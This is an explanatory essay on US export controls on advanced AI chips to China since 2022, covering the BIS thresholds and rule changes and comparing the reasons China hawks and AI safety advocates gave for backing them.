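# Chip export controls as common ground between AI safety advocates and China hawks

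## The chip controls and the two groups that backed them

Since October 2022 the United States has required companies to get a government licence before selling advanced AI chips to China, and for most of that time it has told applicants to expect a refusal. These chips are processors powerful enough to train or run leading AI models. The best-known are the A100, H100 and H200 from the American company Nvidia. The licence requirement is an export control, a rule that allows listed goods, software or knowledge to go to foreign buyers only with official permission. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, issues and enforces these rules.

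AI safety advocates and China hawks backed the chip controls for different reasons. The safety advocates wanted fewer developers of dangerous systems and more time to make such systems safe. The hawks wanted the United States to stay ahead of a rival government. Each group could support the controls without accepting the other's reasons, so it is unclear whether they shared a view of AI and China or agreed only about chips.

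### Why chips can be restricted

Companies train leading AI models on thousands of chips, wired together in a data centre so that they can exchange intermediate results. Governments can control this computing power, usually called compute, more easily than the other ingredients of AI. Research papers and code can be sent abroad in seconds, but chips have to be physically shipped, and a buyer who lacks them cannot simply make copies.

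Production is also unusually concentrated. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, lists four chokepoints that American firms dominated in 2022: the design of AI chips, the software used to design them, the machines that make them, and those machines' components.

CSIS cited an estimate that Nvidia accounted for 95 per cent of AI chip sales in China. A customer who leaves Nvidia also has to give up CUDA, the company's programming software, and solve many hard problems that CUDA handles for free. Three firms (Synopsys, Cadence and the Siemens subsidiary Mentor Graphics) led the market for chip design software, and all three had most of their staff in the United States. Other companies, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, manufacture Nvidia's chips. China's most advanced processor manufacturer,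 SMIC, reached mass production of 14-nanometre chips only in 2022, eight years after Intel. Every advanced chip factory in the world depended on American machines, and many had American technicians on site to keep them running. ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan are also important toolmakers, so members of Congress have proposed pressing the Dutch and Japanese governments for restrictions of their own, according to a Reuters report in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard.

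American law reaches foreign companies in this supply chain through the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export law to a foreign factory's product if the maker used certain American software or equipment. A Taiwanese factory therefore needs a licence from Washington to make a high-end AI chip for a Chinese designer, and it risks losing its supply of American machines if it goes ahead without one.

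The controls cover every buyer in China because narrower ones had failed. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its Xeon processors to Chinese military supercomputer centres, including the National University of Defense Technology. But shell companies kept supplying the chips, and according to CSIS the university's later supercomputers still ran on them. China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which gives the armed forces access to the best commercial technology, made it even harder to sell chips to Chinese companies without the military getting them.

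### How the rules draw the line

An exporter has to be able to tell from a data sheet whether a chip needs a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required one for chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and had a processing score of at least 4,800. The score is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip reaches 4,800 with 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Chips can generally do more operations on shorter numbers, so the score stays roughly the same whichever speed the manufacturer advertises.

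Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Its score is therefore 312 × 16 = 4,992, 4 per cent over the threshold, and its links run at exactly 600 gigabytes a second, so it needed a licence. BIS meant to control this class of product. Kendler (2022), in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, told exporters that the measures applied only to the most advanced chips and supercomputers in existence. The bandwidth test deliberately confined the control to chips that customers link together by the thousand and excluded the powerful graphics processors in video game consoles.

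The 2022 rule also left an opening, and Nvidia had a product to fit it within weeks. Euronews (2022) carried a Reuters report on the A800, a chip for Chinese customers. Its links ran at 400 gigabytes a second, and according to Nvidia's specifications it had the same processing speed as the A100. The rule covered any chip "programmable to have" the higher link speed, but Nvidia's spokesperson said the A800 met the government's test and "cannot be programmed to exceed it". At least two Chinese server makers were already offering the A800, one in a product it had earlier promoted with the A100.

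A year later BIS dropped the bandwidth test. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), officials explained that they had learned of chips outside the original control that were nearly as good for training AI models. They kept the threshold of 4,800 and gave the score a formal name, total processing performance, with this formula:

total processing performance = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps a second) × (bit length)

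The factor of two is there because the industry counts a multiplication and the addition after it as two operations. For the A100, the score is 2 × 156 × 16, or 4,992 again. The A800 has the same score, and it also needed a licence from 17 November 2023, when link speed stopped being a criterion.

A single threshold would have invited another workaround, since buyers could combine three chips that score 1,600 each to match one chip at the limit. BIS therefore added a second measure, performance density, which is the score divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. A data-centre chip that scores 1,600 or more falls into the strictest class if its density is at least 5.92. A chip that scores exactly 1,600 reaches that density if its silicon measures about 270 square millimetres or less. If its silicon is larger, up to 500 square millimetres, the chip falls into a milder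 class, and the exporter may notify BIS of a sale to China and ship the goods if officials don't object within 25 days. Chips for gaming and other uses outside data centres stayed exempt below a score of 4,800.

Chip designers continued to design to the thresholds. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, performs about 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which the milder class starts for a chip of its size. None of these scores measures how quickly a chip reads from its memory, which matters a great deal to a company running a finished model for many users, and the H20 reads from memory quickly. Engineers can use a numerical threshold like this as a guide to what to build next, and BIS has had to revise it with that in mind.

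The thresholds determine only whether a seller needs a licence. Officials grant or refuse licences under a policy that can change without changing the thresholds. In 2022 BIS announced a "presumption of denial" for most applications, and CSIS described the result as a licence requirement in law and a ban in practice. In December 2025 the government decided to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, which scores more than three times the limit. It did this by changing which licences it would grant, without raising the limit.

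The newest rule covers chips that never enter China. A Chinese company can rent time on Nvidia processors in a Malaysian data centre, for example, and train its models from home. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", presents the measure as a way to bring remote access into line with the existing controls on shipments. According to Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller anywhere in the world needs a licence if it knows that the chips are going to a data centre that will provide restricted companies with more than 12 million points of total processing performance. Restricted companies are those based in China or in other countries under a US arms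 embargo. The total includes data centres that share work over a network, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting a cluster between two buildings.

Twelve million points is about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. The figure is plausible because it implies about 16,000 points a chip, which fits Nvidia's specifications. The same allowance would cover about 2,400 of the older A100s. Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies.

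### The measures in order

The country-wide controls grew out of measures against one Chinese telecommunications firm, Huawei. In 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that American suppliers need a licence to serve. Huawei could still have its own designs manufactured in Taiwan until 2020, when Commerce applied the foreign direct product rule to it. CSIS noted that the 2022 controls were enforced in very similar ways, and that the earlier action had driven Huawei's chip design subsidiary out of the market for several years.

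| Date | Measure | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Huawei joins the Entity List | American suppliers need a licence to sell to the company |
| May and August 2020 | Foreign direct product rule for Huawei | Foreign factories that use American technology need a licence to make chips for it |
| 7 October 2022 | First country-wide chip controls | Licence for chips that meet both the score and the bandwidth test; limits on chipmaking machines and on help from Americans |
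| October 2023 | Revised thresholds | Bandwidth test goes, performance density comes in; wider list of countries |
| December 2024 | Further controls on chipmaking | New limits on machines and on high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips; 140 additions to the Entity List |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Framework | Limits on AI chip exports to most countries; control on the weights of some models |
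| April 2025 | H20 decision | Nvidia needs a licence to sell the H20 to China |
| May 2025 | End of enforcement | Commerce announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Framework |
| July 2025 | H20 reversal | Government tells Nvidia that it will grant H20 licences |
| December 2025 | H200 decision | President Trump announces sales to approved Chinese customers |
| November 2026 | Remote-access rule | Licence for chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies on a large scale; formal end of the AI Diffusion Framework |

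Sources give different dates for the last entry. The BIS press release is dated 15 November, Morrison Foerster says BIS filed the text on 16 November, and Reuters dated the Commerce Department's announcement to 17 November. The rule took effect on 19 November.

The AI Diffusion Framework was the broadest of these measures and had the least effect. The Biden administration issued it in its last weeks as a worldwide licensing system with tiers of countries, and the Trump administration never applied it. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), another law firm's note, lists what the 2026 rule removed, including the worldwide licence requirement and the control on model weights, the learned numerical values that make up a trained AI system. Without the weights control, the rules again restrict the hardware and the knowledge needed to make it, but not the finished model.

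Morrison Foerster's lawyers see a clear long-term trend towards tighter controls, though it has come "in fits and starts". The H20 and H200 decisions are the main moves to loosen them. These decisions have had little visible commercial effect so far. Nvidia said in August 2026 that its revenue from chip sales to Chinese data centres was close to zero.

### Safety advocates and China hawks

An AI safety advocate here means a person or organisation whose main concern is catastrophe from advanced AI, whoever builds it. The catastrophe may come from loss of control, when an AI system pursues goals that its developers did not intend and cannot stop, or from large-scale misuse, such as making biological weapons. A typical advocate is the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit that organised a 2023 statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. A China hawk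 is a person or organisation that sees China's government as the main threat and wants to limit its military, economic or technological power. An example is the US House of Representatives' select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, set up in 2023.

The two groups have different concerns. If an American company with no Chinese competitor were about to build a system it could not reliably control, safety advocates would object just as strongly as if China were involved, while China hawks would have no particular reason to object as a matter of China policy. If China were pulling ahead in a technology that carried no risk of catastrophe, such as commercial shipbuilding, the hawks would worry, but the issue would fall outside the safety advocates' work.

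Many people share the concerns of both groups. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has written at length about catastrophic risk from AI. In 2024 he also proposed what he called an entente strategy, in which allied democracies secure a lead in AI, restrict their rivals' access to chips, and then offer those rivals benefits in return for cooperation. (A lead is the time by which one country's best AI systems are ahead of another's.) When someone holds both concerns, their support for the chip controls doesn't depend on an alliance between the groups. The two labels also don't cover every view on the policy. Some safety advocates opposed the controls, and many supporters in government thought mainly about military procurement.

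BIS justified the controls on the same grounds as the hawks. In the 2022 rule, it cited China's use of advanced computing in nuclear and hypersonic weapons, military planning and the surveillance of its citizens. Kendler told exporters that the aim was no longer a relative advantage over competitors but "to maintain as large of a lead as possible". In the 2023 rule, BIS referred to frontier AI models with "capabilities of concern", which is closer to the language of safety advocates, but its concern was that such models would help China design weapons and run military operations. Safety advocates who welcomed either rule were therefore supporting a measure whose official purpose differed from their own.

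### Two ways to understand the agreement

In the study of social movements, a frame is a shared way of making sense of an issue. In 1988, the sociologists David Snow and Robert Benford distinguished between diagnostic frames, which are accounts of a problem and its causes, and prognostic frames, which are accounts of what people should do about it. The two groups' prognostic frames overlapped on chips, because both wanted to keep the best processors out of China, but their diagnostic frames differed. Hawks believe the danger comes from the Chinese government and see powerful AI in American hands as part of the remedy. Safety advocates believe it comes from the AI systems themselves and from racing, the habit of developing AI faster and with less care because a rival might get there first. In their view, an American company can contribute to that danger as much as a Chinese one.

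*Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation* (Snow, Rochford and colleagues, 1986) draws on field research in two religious movements, the peace movement and several neighbourhood movements to describe how organisations align their outlook with that of potential supporters. The simplest of the four processes it identifies is frame bridging, in which someone links two compatible but unconnected accounts of an issue and the people who hold them begin to act together. Much of this work concerns how movements find members, so applying it to two circles of policy specialists in Washington extends it. The two frames must still be compatible, which is the difficult part here. If racing is one of the causes of the danger, a policy that aims at the largest possible lead may be a remedy in the China hawks' frame but part of the problem in the safety advocates' frame.

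The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a different kind of agreement in his 1995 article *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*. He wrote mainly about the courts, where judges who would never agree on a general theory of, say, free speech can still agree on how to decide a case, often by leaving the theory out. The same happens in ordinary politics. Some people want to protect endangered species because they think nature has value in itself, and others because they expect medicines from it, but both can vote for the same law. Sunstein thought this was mostly a strength, because it lets people who disagree about fundamental matters live under common rules without giving up their convictions.

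The two concepts lead to different expectations for the chip alliance. If safety advocates and hawks had bridged their frames, each would have come to see the other's concern as part of its own problem, and they should have been able to take joint positions on issues other than chips. If they had an incompletely theorized agreement, each side's support for the controls could have been sincere and durable, but it would have given them no guidance on anything else. The agreement should then have ended at the next policy question where their reasons led to different answers. Sunstein was interested in why such agreements work and did not make this prediction, but it follows because the parties settled a result and left the principle open.

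Some later events, such as a new bill to tighten the chip rules, would not distinguish the two kinds of alliance, because either would support the bill. Questions on which the two groups' diagnoses lead to different answers are more informative. One is whether Washington should impose binding safety rules on American AI companies, which a safety advocate wants for their own sake and a hawk may see as helping Beijing. Another is whether the United States should give up part of its lead to develop AI more slowly and carefully. A third is whether it should offer China access to chips in exchange for an AI agreement that both sides can verify.

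The two groups could also end up with common positions because one of them adopted the other's diagnosis. For instance, safety advocates might come to regard the Chinese government as the chief danger and worry less about American laboratories. From the outside, this would look like successful frame bridging. Telling it apart from frame bridging requires checking what safety advocates continued to ask of American companies and whether they still wanted agreements with China.

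## The rivalry case for denying China advanced chips

Three weeks before the October 2022 controls, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, announced the principle behind them. American export policy had long followed what he called a "sliding scale", which required the United States to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, rejected that standard for advanced logic and memory chips, saying "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible".

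Tarun Chhabra, who coordinated technology policy on Biden's National Security Council and now runs national security policy at Anthropic, defends the change on historical grounds. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, a September 2025 interview, he says the United States and its allies never aimed to keep the Soviet Union just two generations behind. The idea of a two-generation lead came after the Soviet collapse, when Washington had no major enemy preparing to fight it. Chhabra believes China is now such an enemy, so the older, stricter approach applies again.

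The House Foreign Affairs Committee heard the case for denying China advanced chips on 14 January 2026, the day after the Commerce Department published its rule allowing H200 sales. The Council on Foreign Relations' *New AI Chip Export Policy* called the rule "strategically incoherent" because it acknowledged serious security risks but still opened a path to the sales. The three witnesses quoted below all opposed the sales. Matt Pottinger was deputy national security adviser under Trump, and Jon Finer held the same post under Biden. Oren Cass is chief economist of American Compass, a conservative think tank.

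Hawks often make four arguments without distinguishing between them. These concern China's military, its surveillance of its own people, computing power as a source of national strength, and AI that improves itself. Each would justify a somewhat different policy.

### Military use

In *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party*, Pottinger (2026) asked the committee to imagine a debate about selling China the propulsion systems that keep American nuclear submarines quiet. He said everyone would laugh at the idea. He thinks H200 sales are a step towards the same result, and he lists ten military fields in which the chips would help China, including nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, drones, biological warfare and training simulations.

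A submarine engine has few civilian uses, however, while most AI chips go to commercial customers. Chhabra answers that commercial AI reaches the Chinese armed forces anyway. He says resistance from China's technology companies ended when Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, disappeared from public view. Chinese cloud companies already provide computing and cybersecurity to the security services, and he sees no reason why they wouldn't provide AI too.

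The military argument depends on this route because weapons laboratories directly use only a small share of the chips. Chhabra's interviewer, Jordan Schneider, guessed that at most 2 per cent go to nuclear modelling and similar work. Chhabra said that in 2022 people found this use the easiest to understand, but that it was too small for export controls to affect much.

If the military argument is right, officials cannot separate safe Chinese customers from dangerous ones, and Congress has reason to treat chips like weapons. Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, proposed doing so. In the committee's *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks* (2026), he says he modelled his AI OVERWATCH Act on Congress's reviews of foreign arms sales. The committee approved the bill a week later, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *House Committee Passes Legislation Protecting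 American Technology* (2026). Innocent Chinese businesses would lose out too, but Chhabra considers this "collateral impact" justified.

There is better evidence that China's military has gained access to American chips than that the chips have made it more capable. Michael Sobolik, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, another conservative think tank, argues in *We Should Starve Adversaries of AI Compute* (2026) that China has already used American chips for military training. His colleague David Feith, in *AI and the American Dream* (2026), cites a Reuters report that two universities close to the Chinese military bought restricted servers. Neither these cases nor Pottinger's list shows how much better a Chinese weapon or operation would be with more H200s.

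### Surveillance and repression

Sullivan also wanted to stop competitors from using American technology "against us or their own people". Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, then the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), told the news site Semafor in *Uncommon Bonds* (2025) that the CCP wanted the best chips partly for its surveillance state and its persecution of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China. At the committee's June 2025 hearing, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, he accused Huawei's chief executive of developing AI that could set off a "Uyghur alarm" and lead to arrests.

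Feith broadens the argument to what he calls "personalized state power". A government can combine a person's voice recordings, location, purchases, medical records and friendships, and AI lets it do this for everyone. He also fears that Beijing will sell such systems to other governments.

This reason for the controls would hold even if war with China were impossible and the American lead were unassailable. It would also apply to any other government that watches its citizens similarly, so it supports something closer to a human rights rule than a China rule. But the thresholds in the regulations match this reason only loosely, because a camera system can recognise faces with processors far weaker than an A100. The kind of surveillance Feith describes, with large models reading the records of a whole population, would probably take many powerful chips, so the controls could matter more there.

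### Compute as national power

In his opening statement, Cass argued that the total computing power in a country is "becoming a key determinant of its technological capabilities", both economic and military. A finished model uses computing power each time it completes a task, a process called inference, so as models do more of a country's work, a country with more and better chips can get more of that work done. Cass cited estimates that the controls had helped the United States build a five-fold advantage in total computing capacity.

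Finer (2026), in *Written Statement of Jon Finer*, called this lead in compute the most important advantage the United States still has in AI. China already has excellent engineers, plenty of data, subsidised electricity and popular free apps, as Pottinger acknowledged, but it lacks chips. Pottinger calls AI "the pivotal technology" and thinks whoever leads in it will be able to lead in almost every other technology.

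Cass added that while supply is tight, each chip sold to China is one that an American company has to wait for. Nvidia had repeatedly said it was sold out, and the industry was short of both advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory.

On this view, it hardly matters whether the buyer is an army or an online shop, because both add to China's capacity. The controls should therefore cover chips that are good at running finished models, such as the H20, as well as those that are good at training new ones, and should extend to chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. In June 2026 Feith urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which is meant to cover those rentals.

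Hawks disagree about how to measure China's computing power. Barath Harithas, in CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, also treats compute as the main unit of competition but thinks national totals are misleading. He asks whether China can gather enough chips for at least one laboratory to match the best American ones. He judged that it could already match the largest American training clusters of the time, which had about 100,000 chips, but would struggle once a single model required millions. Every extra chip helps China by Cass's measure, whereas Harithas gives much less weight to chips scattered among many companies until someone brings them together.

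Jason Hsu (2026), in *Trump's H200 Chip Shift Exposes the Real Battleground in the AI Race*, goes further and welcomes the H200 decision. Hsu, also at the Hudson Institute, thinks that denying China individual chips matters less strategically than it once did, and that data centres, power supply and speed of deployment will decide the next phase of the race. So a hawk can see AI capacity as national power and still doubt that chip controls are the best way to protect it.

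### AI that improves itself

With most technologies, a follower can copy the leader cheaply and catch up. AI may be different because it can help build better AI. As Mast put it, "the further you get ahead, the further you get ahead". A country with slightly better systems would use them to speed up its research and build still better ones, so its lead would grow.

People who make this argument usually expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans at most kinds of work. According to Harithas, strategic planners think the first country to reach AGI "will usher in the hundred-year dynasty". Chhabra is more cautious, but he expects transformative capabilities within about three years and considers even a 60 or 70 per cent chance of them reason enough to prepare. He concludes that "we shouldn't try to make this a close race".

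If the self-improvement argument is right, controls that delayed China by only a few years could decide the outcome, even if Chinese factories later caught up, and Nvidia's lost sales would be trivial by comparison. Sullivan and Tal Feldman considered this possibility in *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026. According to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026), they recommended controls "to the limits of enforceability" if superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, is achievable and China is racing towards it.

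It isn't clear that China is pursuing AGI. Krishnamoorthi told the 2025 hearing that the country was "making an all-out push to dominate AGI". Kyle Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, told the same committee that Chinese policymakers' goal was to put AI to use, not to reach AGI. If Chan is right, a self-reinforcing lead may still be possible, but there is less reason to think Beijing is about to gain one.

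The Brookings commentary also argued that strict controls make sense only if superintelligence is near. It said AI progress had plateaued, so Trump was probably right to loosen the controls. The claim of a plateau soon became hard to defend. By June, Feith was citing Anthropic's Mythos model as a warning of how powerful AI-enabled hacking may become.

But the argument would be too sweeping even if progress had stopped. Better targeting, wider surveillance and higher economic output require useful AI, but not AGI. Cass's statement mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. Only the self-improvement argument depends on something like AGI arriving soon.

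A hawk can therefore support the controls while thinking that fears of losing control of AI are exaggerated. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defence software company Palantir, comes close to this position. According to Briefly's *Palantir CTO says AI doomerism is driven by a lack of religion*, he called such fears a "fundraising shtick" and expects AI to change warfare more in degree than in kind. In Tom's Hardware's *Palantir chief takes a jab at Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, he defends "China hawks" against their critics, though he was discussing economic dependence on China in general. Krishnamoorthi, by contrast, takes loss of control seriously. He showed the 2025 hearing a clip from *The Matrix*, proposed an AGI Safety Act, and said that neither American nor Chinese AI should come out "until we know it is safe".

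### Does denial make China self-reliant?

The most common objection is that the controls help Chinese chipmakers. A Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei, which can spend the revenue on better chips. According to BusinessWorld's *Trump's greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*, the Trump administration, led on this by its AI adviser David Sacks, argued that selling American chips to China would discourage Huawei and others from redoubling their efforts. Asia Financial reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also wants Chinese programmers to keep working on Nvidia's systems.

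Gregory Allen, an adviser at CSIS, gave a Senate subcommittee the fullest reply in *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025). He argues that Beijing had already chosen self-reliance and that no American policy would change that. China published targets for making its own chips in 2015, seven years before the country-wide controls. It came to dominate solar cells and the machines that make them, although the United States put no export controls on that equipment. Tesla even helped its Chinese rivals, because its Shanghai factory came to source more than 95 per cent of its parts from local suppliers that now serve them.

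Chhabra summarises the pattern as "buy it until you can make it". Pottinger quotes a similar remark by Wei Shaojun, vice-chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, that the purpose of importing technology is "to catch up better". Chhabra also doubts that Nvidia's software would keep Chinese customers loyal. Anthropic already trains models on Amazon's chips and Google on its own, and a determined state could also switch to other chips.

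Allen concedes that American pressure made China more determined. After Washington acted against the telecommunications company ZTE in 2018, Chinese leaders spoke of a turning point. The memory-chip maker YMTC and its suppliers then assigned more than 800 people to removing American technology, though no significant controls applied to YMTC at the time. But Allen distinguishes how much China wants self-reliance from how fast it can achieve it. He cites a 2024 analysis in which Bernstein Research expected China to beat its targets in chip design and manufacturing but perhaps miss those in equipment and materials. In Allen's reading, the difficulty of each technology predicted progress better than the controls did.

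YMTC is an awkward example for Allen, because the company was acting on a fear of controls, and American policy had helped create that fear. Solar power shows that China can succeed without controls, but not how quickly its chipmakers would have advanced without them. Allen claims only that controls do not always speed up self-reliance and that sales do not always slow it down. This answers Sacks's general argument, but it doesn't settle how much the controls have helped Huawei.

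Withholding chips from China makes controls on chipmaking machines more important. If the United States withheld chips but sold the machines, Huawei would have both a protected market and the means to supply it. Allen considers the equipment controls the most important, and Pottinger wants Dutch and Japanese companies to stop servicing machines in Chinese factories.

### What the case implies beyond chips

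Sullivan's four-part strategy combined denying technology to rivals with investing in American science and industry, recruiting skilled people, and working more closely with allies. If the reason to deny China chips is that the United States has to stay ahead, it also has to build quickly at home. At the 2025 hearing Thomas Mahnken, who heads a defence think tank, warned that the country could fail if "we take counsel of our fears" and slow down enough for China to overtake it. Feith sees no conflict between regulating American AI companies lightly and strictly limiting what they export, arguing that Washington would never have sold rockets to the Soviet Union.

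Hawks also want the United States to keep its lead. Sullivan's formula sets no upper limit on that lead, so even a large one would not justify giving some of it up. Pottinger is happy for China's rulers to spend hundreds of billions of dollars "only to stay in second place". On this reasoning, a deliberate American slowdown would give back what the controls had gained.

The same outlook makes hawks wary of bargains with Beijing. Finer told the committee that American hopes for China after it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001 had proved "wildly optimistic and just plain wrong". The Biden administration refused to negotiate over the chip controls when Chinese officials tried to link them to trade disputes, and Finer urged Congress to maintain that position. Cass scorned Huang's advice to take the Chinese Communist Party's statements "at face value".

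The rivalry case does not rule out talks with China. Finer said he was not calling for "zero-sum competition", and Sullivan described the Biden approach on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution as "compete like hell" alongside intensive diplomacy to prevent conflict. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official now at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told the 2025 hearing that the United States should consider narrow talks with China if uncontrollable AI seemed imminent. His message to Beijing would begin with "America will outcompete you", and he would discuss limits on superintelligence only if the two sides could find a way to verify them.

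## The safety case for the same restrictions

Safety advocates who backed the chip controls had to explain how denying chips to one country would reduce a danger that American companies also create. They made three main arguments. The first was that having fewer developers working on the most powerful systems means fewer chances of an accident and fewer parties to bring into an agreement. The second was that a country with a bigger lead can slow down for safety work without losing it. The third was that controlling the chips gives Washington something to offer China in a negotiation, and a way to check that both sides comply with a deal.

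All of this depends on choices that the controls do not require. The remaining developers would have to stop racing one another, the leader would have to use its extra time, and a government would have to give up chips in return for restraint.

### Caution and competition

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, described the underlying dilemma in 2021, a year before the country-wide controls. *How to make the best of the most important century?*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, contrasts two frames for thinking about AI that could transform the world. In the "competition" frame, the most important question is who builds such AI first, because that government or company will make the crucial decisions. In the "caution" frame, many of the worst outcomes come from building it too quickly or carelessly, whoever does so.

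Karnofsky thinks the worst outcome is that AI with its own objectives sidelines or kills humanity. He thinks it would be slightly less bad if rival powers with advanced AI tried frantically to outpace each other and perhaps went to war. He would prefer that they negotiate a settlement, and would most like to see enough coordination to put off irreversible decisions while people work out what they want.

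The two frames often lead to opposite policies. People in the competition frame tend to favour fast development and an adversarial foreign policy. Karnofsky's suggestions for the cautious include building trust between the major powers, discouraging investment in AI research and "pushing back against hawkish foreign relations moves". A ban on selling chips to China seems to conflict with these suggestions, but he also notes in passing that a cautious person might favour moving fast now, so that one country gets a clear enough lead to "take its time" later. He wasn't discussing chip controls, but much of the safety case for them builds on this exception.

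Karnofsky gives serious weight to both frames but worries that people will overrate competition, because he thinks beating the bad guys is more exciting than avoiding a shared mistake, and speeding up a favoured company is also lucrative. A lot depends on how hard alignment is, the technical problem of building AI that reliably does what its makers intend. Karnofsky cites an informal survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, in which estimates of the chance that alignment problems would drastically worsen the future ranged from below 5 per cent to above 95 per cent. Someone at the low end has little reason to give up any of a lead over China for safety, while someone at the high end might give up nearly all of it.

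### Governing AI through chips

Compute governance means using control over AI chips to monitor, limit or verify AI development. A government could apply it entirely to companies at home, so it doesn't require a foreign rival. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why it appeals to people worried about AI in general. Chips are hard to copy and easy to find and count. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, for example, draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. In 2022 AI chips for data centres made up fewer than 1 in 400,000 of all chips produced, so a government could regulate them without regulating phones and laptops.

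According to Sastry and colleagues, policymakers can use chips to improve visibility (knowing who is developing powerful AI), allocation (influencing who gets to develop it) and enforcement (making developers follow rules). Export controls work mainly through allocation, which the paper calls "a blunt tool" because officials have to know in advance which users will do harm. Governments cannot yet reliably monitor what an exported chip does, so the controls depend on who the buyer is, and a Chinese hospital that wants to train a large model to read scans falls under the same rule as a weapons laboratory.

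The paper describes the American controls as an example of compute governance but notes that it isn't endorsing existing policies as wise or effective. Some safety advocates still welcomed the 2022 rule as proof that a government could regulate AI through hardware, and hoped more precise measures would follow.

### Fewer developers at the frontier

The simplest safety argument is that each organisation building a frontier system, one of the most capable of its time, is a separate source of catastrophic risk. If the controls keep advanced chips from Chinese developers, fewer organisations can build such a system, and the overall risk falls.

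Silicon Ranch's *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, a blog essay replying to a critic of that label, accepts this reasoning but rejects the way American researchers often apply it. They assume that everyone, including researchers in China, should support the controls because everyone wants to avoid extinction. The essay says they have forgotten to ask "who gets to hold the keys", since people can agree that powerful AI would be safer in fewer hands and still disagree completely about whose. The author thinks the controls make the world safer but says Americans should not expect Chinese colleagues to help with them.

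The size of the safety gain depends on how many developers are left. In an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei named Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and perhaps Meta and xAI as the big companies able to train frontier AI, and said the Chinese company DeepSeek was perhaps joining them. On that count, excluding DeepSeek would leave five of the six developers.

If one of six developers drops out, how the other five behave matters at least as much as the reduction in their number. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each developer independently has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. With six developers, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26.5 per cent. With five, it is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6 per cent. If those five become slightly more reckless and the chance for each rises to 6 per cent, the total is 26.6 per cent, about the same as with six. If they become slightly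 more careful and the chance for each falls to 4 per cent, the total is 18.5 per cent.

Export controls could lead American AI companies to slow down or speed up. The companies have less reason to hurry if their Chinese competitors are far behind. But OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also compete with one another for customers, and the controls don't change that. Officials who announce that the country must keep the largest possible lead may give these companies another reason to hurry.

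Agreement should be easier with fewer developers, especially if they share a government. Congress can bind five American companies with one law, but binding a Chinese company would require a treaty. Sastry and colleagues mention a similar reason for limiting the number of countries with large amounts of compute, since coordination on responsible use could become harder as more states acquire it. But controls that only delay China don't remove it from the negotiation. If China is ten months behind, it will reach the same dangerous capabilities ten months later, so any lasting agreement still has to include it.

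Having fewer developers also has disadvantages. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that several organisations working in parallel may try different approaches to safety and learn from one another. They also warn that concentrating control over compute could entrench the powerful. Safety advocates who fear large-scale misuse of AI cannot easily dismiss that danger.

Even a successful exclusion would probably be temporary. Researchers find ways to reach a given level of performance with less computation each year, so many more companies will eventually be able to train a model that only a handful can train today. The best models will be more capable by then, and Sastry and colleagues expect those models to stay with a few developers for as long as extra computing power keeps improving them. That is good enough for someone who cares about relative advantage, as hawks generally do, but less reassuring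 for someone who thinks a particular capability, such as designing a pathogen, is dangerous whenever a developer reaches it.

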